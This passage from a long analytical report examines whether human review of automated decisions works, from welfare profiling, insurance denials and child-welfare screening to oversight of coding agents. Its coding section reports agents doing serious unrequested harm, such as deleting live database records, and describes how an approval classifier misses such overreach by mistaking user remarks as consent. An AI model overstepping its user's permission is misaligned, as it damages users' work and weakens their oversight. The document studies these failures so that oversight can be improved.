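California's rule is the only one in the table that makes the software's output unusable when the check fails. Under the others, the decision stands even if the reviewer found no problems because she did not check.

### Does required review make bad systems respectable?

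Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 require that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, for reasons that experiments in this field support. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed or controversial algorithm acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and vendors can then shift responsibility for the damage to the people who operate the system.

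In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge should not have considered a commercial risk score in sentencing him, because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed such scores, partly because the judge had discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It required a written warning about the score's limits. The court's reasoning relied on judges to notice when a score is wrong, but it did not have to establish whether they do.

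Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that any proposed human review works. The public would then have to approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could start using the algorithm.

An agency's justification can also become a formality. A council committee that receives a 200-page assessment on Friday and votes on Monday is in much the same position as a reviewer with 29 seconds per file. Human review also has uses that Green's argument about errors doesn't cover. Someone whose benefits have stopped may need to explain to a person that the bank statement belongs to her brother, which she can't do with a committee that approved the software two years earlier.

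His demand for evidence is easier to defend, and it doesn't require giving up on reviewers. Spatola (2026) reaches a similar view in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary on American policy at a time when several states are writing human review into law. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. In his own research, people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became less able to detect even obvious errors.

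### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued in a 2019 article that an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation. Public discussion then focused largely on their errors.

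In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and intervene. American safety investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber for not guarding against complacency in its operators. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

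She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But decades of research had shown that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, and the company had designed a job that required someone to do it well.

A legal duty of human review can leave an office reviewer to take the blame for decisions that others shaped. Her name is on the refusal, but the file doesn't name the people who bought the software and set her quota. The AI Act gives her some protection by requiring that overseers have training and authority, because she could point to what her employer failed to provide. California's notice states that a human corroborated the decision, so the employee may direct his complaint at that person.

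### Job centres in Poland and judges in Kentucky

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer scored their answers in an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, those scored as hardest to place, were eligible for very little. Staff could change the profile if they disagreed.

Staff changed the profile the program had assigned in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. If the program put 5% of people in the wrong profile and every change staff made was right, they corrected only about 12% of the mistakes (0.58 divided by 5).

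Poland's constitutional court ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the government had used a ministerial regulation to set out which data to collect, when it needed a statute. The government abolished profiling the following year. The court's objection would have applied even if staff had corrected every mistake.

American judges departed from their software much more often. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters expected far fewer people to stay in jail. The economist Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

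*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises similar research and attributes the weak results largely to how unevenly judges followed the tools. In Kentucky, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so the racial gap in detention grew.

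The Polish staff almost never disagreed with the computer and the Kentucky judges often did, but neither pattern is good evidence that human review was working. Under a law that counted overrides as proof of meaningful review, the judges would pass even though some of their overrides made the outcome less fair.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna used a program that compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for that condition. If a claim didn't match the list, it went to one of the company's doctors for denial. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

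At about 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took Cigna's doctors about 100 hours. Reading each file for three minutes would have taken 15,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening any of the files. Cigna replied that the program was simple software to speed up payment for routine care, and that nobody was refused treatment because the review came afterwards. Even so, a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may have to pay the bill.

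Nobody can assess a patient's medical need in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' review was nominal. That figure doesn't show that any particular denial was wrong, and many of the claims probably did fall outside the company's rules.

Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to go ahead. Under their insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge accepted that leaving that decision to an algorithm could conflict with the plans' terms. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional to make such decisions. PYMNTS reports that another law, signed on the same day as the No Robo Bosses Act, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

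None of these laws sets a minimum review time, so a doctor who spent ten seconds per file, eight times Cigna's average, would still count as a licensed professional making the decision.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency went further and removed most of the checking through an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. Before that, when what benefit recipients declared didn't match their tax records, an officer would contact employers or ask for payslips. The agency had handled about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and under the scheme it was soon sending a reported 20,000 letters a week.

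The method contained a basic error. The tax office knew people's yearly income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the program divided the yearly figure by 26. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claims benefits for the half in which she earns nothing. The program spreads her A$13,000 evenly across the year, calculates that she earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she declared zero, and sends her a debt notice.

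An officer could have seen the mistake from a single payslip, but the scheme required the recipient to prove it, sometimes years later, with documents she might no longer have. This left the reviewing to the person with the least time and money of anyone involved.

The government conceded in a 2019 court case that such a debt was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, on top of an earlier settlement.

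Robodebt is evidence against reading Green's argument to mean that human review is useless. The officers who used to contact employers were slow, but they had access to information that the program lacked, and removing them allowed a simple mistake to reach hundreds of thousands of people. Human review would not have been enough if an officer had only signed the averaged figures, though, because the scheme's legal basis was wrong from the start.

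### Workers who resisted wrong scores

The best-known official record of people catching a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a risk score from 1 to 20.

The tool uses hundreds of items from county records, including those on earlier welfare cases, criminal justice contacts and behavioural health. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", though a worker can still decline to investigate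 with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some items, making some displayed scores too high or too low. The error allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to recalculate the scores and compare what workers did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong, which would have been unethical to set up as an experiment. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

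The tool changed which cases workers investigated. They chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones, but the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county could investigate only a limited number.

| Cases | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Correct score at the "mandatory" level, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score at the "mandatory" level, after the tool | 71% |
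| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11–15, correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, other cases | about 30% |

Workers declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory on the screen, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. They were best at catching scores that were too low. Cases that should have been labelled mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

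The workers also seem to have chosen these cases well. After an investigation, a social worker who has visited the family decides whether to open a case. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Workers investigated 57% of the cases that the screen wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. Some families may therefore have received unnecessary visits because of a database fault, though some of these visits may have been reasonable, since a case with a true score of 17 is also worrying.

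The recalculated scores also call for caution because they used later records, which officials update as a case develops, for example when they identify a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation can cause these updates, so some scores may look too low in hindsight partly because workers investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so workers did not often see a score that was far off.

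### What made the difference in Allegheny

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, so their explanations are informed guesses based on the data and conversations with county staff. The most important explanation is probably that workers had heard the call and could open the same records the tool used. When a faulty query left a family's earlier cases out of the tool's data, the worker could still see them. The Polish staff met their clients in person but had little time, and the Cigna doctors had little time and did not see the patients.

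The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they could read the raw records. Bainbridge's warning about deskilling applies here, because staff who start with the tool may be worse at noticing its errors. A study that ends 17 months after the launch can't show whether they are.

The tool showed a number without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault, because a worker could have seen a zero where she knew there were earlier cases. But an explanation might also have persuaded her not to open the records, and the experiments on written explanations make that seem at least as likely.

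Distrust may also have helped. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier interviews with call workers who had received very little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They made a shared game of working out how it behaved. Distrust alone would not explain the results, since workers who ignored the score would not have changed their choices after its introduction. But people who are curious about how a program goes wrong are likely to notice when it does, though withholding information from staff would be a poor way to encourage that curiosity.

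A randomized trial in another county supports the idea that information is the main factor. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 reports of child maltreatment. Teams of about five workers discussed each report in the morning and chose which families to investigate. For about half of the families, selected at random, the teams could also consult a similar score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. They were free to disagree with it.

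Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards, although the teams investigated the same share of families. The number of investigations for high-scoring children did not rise, so the teams did not achieve this by following the score. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score saved workers from searching through a family's history, so they talked more about what had changed since the last report.

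Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to calculate this because the law did not allow a group in which the tool made the decisions. They suggest that the combination worked because the workers had information the tool lacked and decided as a group. Larger teams also achieved fairer results. One of the tool's developers helps lead the research programme that includes the trial, but the main outcome came from hospital records, which neither the workers nor the developers could influence.

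The program estimated how likely a child was to end up in foster care, but the workers had to decide whether a visit would help. A high-risk family that the county already knows well may gain little from another visit, so an override can be correct even when the score is accurate. A caseworker who approves a finished benefits decision has no separate question to answer, and she may find much less to add.

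### What the files can and cannot show

Administrative records are good at showing that a review didn't happen. Time stamps showing that a file was open for 1.2 seconds rule out careful reading, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to use such time stamps in future AI Act cases. But time stamps showing that a file was open for five minutes don't prove that the reviewer read anything, because the reviewer may have been on the phone.

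Counts of overrides can be incomplete. A job-centre clerk who thinks the program will put a client in the wrong profile can change interview answers until it gives the profile the clerk thinks is right, and the file will then show that the clerk agreed with the program. A system that makes people justify every disagreement may also record only the disagreements they cared enough about to write down.

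Judging whether an override was right requires knowing the right answer, which most files don't contain. If Allegheny's workers decline to investigate a family, the county may never learn whether the child was safe. If they do investigate, the investigation itself can lead to the child's removal, which makes a high score look accurate.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that whether the tool or the workers appeared more accurate depended on the data used. In the original analysis, decisions by the tool alone would have been accurate for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for workers using the tool. The county then supplied the data it used, in which some identification errors had been corrected. With those data, the figures became 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The researchers concluded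 that they could not determine from the records which was more accurate. They also objected that scoring workers by the tool's own targets is like judging players at a game they are "not actually playing".

The study's findings on race held up better. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which reduced the gap from 17.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of the reduction may reflect the study's cutoff for the tool, since the rule of investigating every child rated high-risk would have covered more children than the workers investigated.

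Appeals give some evidence about errors, but only in the decisions people contest. Families are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over a program that predicts how long patients need care in a nursing facility, and in February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials and that over 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would not be reviewed again. The people who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the true error rate is likely to be well below 90%, but the appeal records don't show how far below.

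Sometimes people don't agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring program whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so women are selected at 75% of the men's rate. The result is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer's reviewer may look at the seven people invited and consider it fair, and a court would apply a third test. An auditor checking whether the reviewer caught the error would first have to decide whether there was one. The auditor also couldn't establish automation bias from this one decision, because that takes evidence from many decisions.

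These cases all involve a score, a category or a yes-or-no recommendation, so the record clearly shows when someone changes the output. Changes to generated text are harder to interpret. Relins and Birks argue that a narrow program's limited output made it possible to say where the machine's contribution ended and the human's responsibility began. If a police officer changes three words in a generated summary, the file shows the edit but, as with the doctors' edited replies to patients, doesn't prove that the officer read the summary carefully. There may also be no agreed standard for what a correct summary would have contained.

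## How programmers check coding agents, from usage logs and interviews

Software projects keep better records of how people check generated text than police forces or hospitals do. Coding agents log whether the user approved an action, and code-hosting sites log who reviewed each change and what they wrote about it. These logs show programmers giving up checks in steps, from approving each command to granting standing permissions, then to approving everything automatically, and finally to letting one AI system review what another wrote.

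Ignorance does not easily explain why some programmers check coding agents poorly. Programmers know that the software makes mistakes, many choose their own settings, and a bad command can destroy their own work.

### Approving each command

Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so a user in manual mode may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

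If both figures count the same thing, rejections fell from seven in 100 to three. The agent may have improved. But many users had also set up rules that approved routine commands automatically, so the remaining requests should have been riskier and drawn more rejections.

A 3% rejection rate, like any low override rate, is weak evidence of how well users check. The comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands.

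Users usually see a plan at the start, in ordinary language, when they still remember what they wanted. The sixtieth request to run a command comes while they are doing something else, and the previous 59 were probably fine. But users may reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they changed their minds or preferred another good approach. So the 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but much weaker evidence that they find the mistakes in them.

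### Standing permissions and automatic approval

Users who tire of permission requests can write a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can delete files as easily as a command can. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule lets the agent run nearly anything; if they are shares of rule writers, about half do.

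A standing permission replaces hundreds of small decisions with one. This can be sensible, but the user has to predict what the agent will try to do. A rule that seemed harmless in a test project still applies when the user starts working on a live database.

Claude Code also has a mode that skips all the checks. According to the August figures, 62% of users had tried it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

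In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's habits change with experience, based on millions of interactions with its models. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work alone for long stretches and stepping in when something looks unusual. They would then have moved from in the loop to on the loop, which is reasonable if they interrupt at the right moments.

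The study doesn't show whether they do. Part of the rise in interruptions is probably automatic, because users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who have switched off approval requests can only interrupt. Users may also interrupt because they thought of a better idea. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns finish without interrupting.

The figures also don't prove that experience makes people less careful. People who dislike the tool may give up long before their 750th session, leaving the enthusiasts. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves as they learned the product. However, the time that agents worked without interruption rose smoothly across model releases. If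 better models were the only cause, it should have jumped with each release, so growing trust is probably part of the explanation.

### An automated check becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode to deal with approval requests that users weren't reading. In this mode, a classifier decides most approvals. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without checks, since the user can undo the edits. The classifier examines nearly everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Human reviewers usually see such explanations, although written reasons swayed the evaluators in the innovation experiment.

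Before the release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The classifier also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

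On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Large business customers could still choose for themselves, though the company planned to change their default too. On 22 October it said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Users were approving requests out of habit, and in its experiment the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Auto mode also lets the agent work for longer without stopping, and Anthropic says that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. This last reason is commercial as well as practical, and the figure may partly reflect that early adopters were already the keenest users.

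Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records in a live database.

This supports the change less strongly than it seems to. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, for instance because they ran longer, auto mode would cause more harm per session. People also chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have done riskier work.

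Whether the new default makes users safer depends on what they did before. Those who skipped all checks now have one. So do those who wrote a rule allowing any Python program, because auto mode sets such broad rules aside. But Anthropic's engineers called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who read every request. The company warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

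After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible backstop, but the user may not have paid attention for an hour, which is the same weakness Bainbridge found in control rooms.

### Fewer human reviews at one company

Code that a programmer carelessly approves during a session may still be checked later. Another programmer customarily reads a pull request before the project merges (accepts) it, and can catch what the author and the agent missed.

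He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, and its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

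When the company reached its target after ten months, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

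The share of pull requests that people commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without commenting stayed at about 50%. To show how much work the reviewers did, the table below converts these percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests and assuming that the earlier shares applied in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
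| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more. But the code grew faster than they could read it, and the number of pull requests that nobody but the author looked at rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This pattern is expected if reviewing time is limited.

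Late in the period the company also began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Part of the fall in human review was therefore due to policy rather than to individual reviewers losing interest. Under such a policy, an organisation knows which changes it has exempted from human review.

### What flat reverts can mean

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly as the company did less human review. If review had been catching serious mistakes, reverts should have become more common. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

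On an optimistic reading, the lost reviews had not been worth much. Even before the mandate, reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment, and they may have checked these very little. The AI reviewers may catch the same mistakes, or people may have saved their attention for risky changes.

On a pessimistic reading, reverts are a poor measure of what went wrong. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. Developers may also leave a faulty change in place and repair it with a new one, which an agent makes easier. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Code that works but is hard to maintain would not show up in reverts or bug fixes for a long time.

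The effect of losing reviews could also be too small to see. Suppose that for every 100 changes they review, human reviewers stop one that would later have been reverted. The share of pull requests with human review fell by 21 points, so the revert rate would rise by only about 0.2 points. A modest improvement in the models would hide that increase.

He and colleagues take the flat figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out harm that appears more slowly. That seems right, and the result is strong evidence against predictions of an immediate collapse. But it comes from one company, and only a count of the faults that each kind of review misses would settle which interpretation is correct.

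### Open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and reviews, so researchers can study many at once. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. They argue for audits in which developers must explain their own work, so they had a reason to look for declining review.

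Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor instead of by pull request.

An invented project shows how this can happen. Nineteen people each submit ten pull requests written with AI, and reviewers look at eight of each person's ten. A twentieth person submits 110, and reviewers look at 60 of them. The review rate is 71% across all pull requests, but 79% when averaged across contributors, almost the same as for ordinary code. The rate per pull request is lower because AI lets a few people submit far more than anyone will read, not because reviewers neglect the typical contributor.

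The count by contributor suggests that reviewers don't treat AI-written code differently in general, but the count by pull request better indicates how much unread code gets into the software, because a fault does the same damage whoever submitted it.

Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that used automation to get at least 300 pull requests merged in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% later. Among projects active throughout, the later figure was about 40%, so part of the decline came from a change in which projects were active.

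Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Regular contributors typically submitted 2.83 times as much code as before, so the rate would have fallen to about 35% if reviewers had written the same number of comments. Reviewers may therefore be putting in as much effort as before, spread over nearly three times the code. The fall for pull requests without signs of AI use could have the same cause, especially as many people use AI without leaving a trace and Bodkin and colleagues could detect it in only 17% of pull requests.

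Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a much larger gap in a different set of popular open-source projects. Of the merged pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent, 79% had received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% of those without a known agent. The share with no feedback was highest for AI-assisted contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. Gao and colleagues report it as about 80%, but their own counts, 11,817 out of 13,618, make it 87%.

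Newcomers usually get the most scrutiny, as did those in the same projects who worked without a known agent. Gao and colleagues guess that the AI-assisted changes may have been small and easy. Projects also merged newcomers' AI-assisted changes after an average of about four hours, compared with almost four days for other newcomers' changes. Some of these people may therefore have had permission to merge their own work, in which case projects were not accepting strangers' code without checking it.

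People paid much more attention to changes submitted by bot accounts. Fewer than 2% of merged bot changes had no human comment or review, and maintainers rejected about 45% of all the changes bots submitted. Reviewers seem warier when the author is obviously a machine. A human name on a pull request suggests that somebody has already read the code, which may no longer be true.

### What programmers do instead of reading

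The logs show how often people check but not what they are thinking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, agreeing on a plan with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Hardly any of the developers watched the agent much. Most had split their work into small tasks, so it was easier to wait for the result.

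The developers put a lot of effort into the plan, which fits the 39% rejection rate. Mistakes are easy to fix before any code exists, and developers know best what they want. Some wrote the central piece of code themselves to guide the agent. A count of approved commands would include none of this oversight.

Reviewing the finished code was harder because the developers hadn't written it. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. If they asked the agent to fix something, they had to reread the code, since the agent might have changed other parts too. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts the developers used instead.

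| Shortcut | Why it is attractive | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan and assume that the agent followed it | A plan is short and in plain language | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accept the code if it passes its tests | Test results take seconds to read | The tests don't cover the fault, or the agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding |
| Skim the code, or the agent's summary of it | Missing or unnecessary parts often stand out | The fault is in a detail that looks normal |
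| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject would take days | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

Passing tests are the best of these substitutes because they check what the code does instead of relying on the agent's claims about it. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would have less to check, but they would still need to know which cases to test. For example, a developer who forgets that a customer's name can contain an apostrophe won't test for one.

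Deferring on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of the four, because people trust the agent most when they are least able to judge its work. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line "and they looked legit", but like the admissions officer reading a German transcript for the first time, he had little basis for judging what he read.

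Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This helps if the agents' mistakes are independent, because two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time would then both be wrong only 1% of the time. But if a vague instruction misleads both, they could make the same mistake nearly 10% of the time.

Developers also checked more when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would rely on. Another, who worked on a larger system, read and approved every line because he expected to have to explain the code to colleagues in a meeting.

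Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair to people who have more code than they have time to check. But a necessary shortcut can still miss errors, and the interviews couldn't measure how many.

### Authors who can't explain their own code

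A larger study a year later, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), looked at the people who receive pull requests. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people emailed the survey gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been the most willing to reply.

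Of those who could compare their reviews with the ones they did before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Review left 56% feeling more drained than before. Most also said they now focused more on broad questions such as design and purpose. This shift can be an improvement if AI tools have dealt with the small mistakes, but some interviewees had made it because they no longer had time for the details.

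Pull request descriptions improved, with 47% of respondents saying that they lacked necessary context less often than before and 20% saying more often. But 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. An agent can write a clear description of code that its user doesn't understand, so reviewers have lost the useful warning sign of an unclear description.

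Reviewers have also lost a way of deciding what to read closely. They used to read the work of colleagues they trusted more quickly than the work of beginners. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Another described asking an author why the code did something and learning that the AI had written it that way and the author had not changed it.

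Programmers who wrote code by hand knew what it did, so at least one person understood a pull request even if the reviewer approved it without comment. When an agent writes the code, there may be no such person. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were AI-authored by the end of the study, and people reviewed these about as often as the others. About 29% of all pull requests were AI-authored and had no human reviewer, so if the programmer who submitted one hadn't read it, nobody had.

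Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In the survey, 82% had done so, mostly to understand a change before judging it, and 78% of those asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But more than half said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

People who used AI for review were slightly more likely to struggle with the number of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. AI review may make each review faster without reducing anyone's workload if the time it saves goes into more pull requests.

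Some organisations now forbid human review of code, while others require it. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while the Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires a human reviewer. The companies that build the models seem to be moving towards StrongDM's position. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite a pseudonymous colleague of his, who said that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of a model read what another has written, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

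## Text published or filed without a close human reading

Code-hosting sites record whether anyone reviewed a change, but newspaper pages and court filings carry no such record. Outsiders can usually tell that nobody checked a text only when it contains something plainly false, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The evidence comes from reports and counts of such cases, and from estimates of how much published text AI wrote.

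### A summer reading list

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times included a special section recommending 15 books for the summer. The authors were real, among them Isabel Allende and Percival Everett, but only five of the books existed, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*. The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the same section.

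Marco Buscaglia, who wrote the book list, admitted in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) that he had used AI for his research and hadn't checked the results. Someone who compiles such a list by hand can hardly include books that don't exist, because they find the titles in catalogues and reviews.

The list reached the newspapers through King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content. Willison (2025), in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, quotes a vice president of the newspaper's owner, who told the news site 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section. The owner had historically not reviewed King Features inserts, mainly because they came from another newspaper publisher. The Sun-Times had therefore gone without this check for years before AI was involved, which was fairly safe as long as the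 writers had to look things up.

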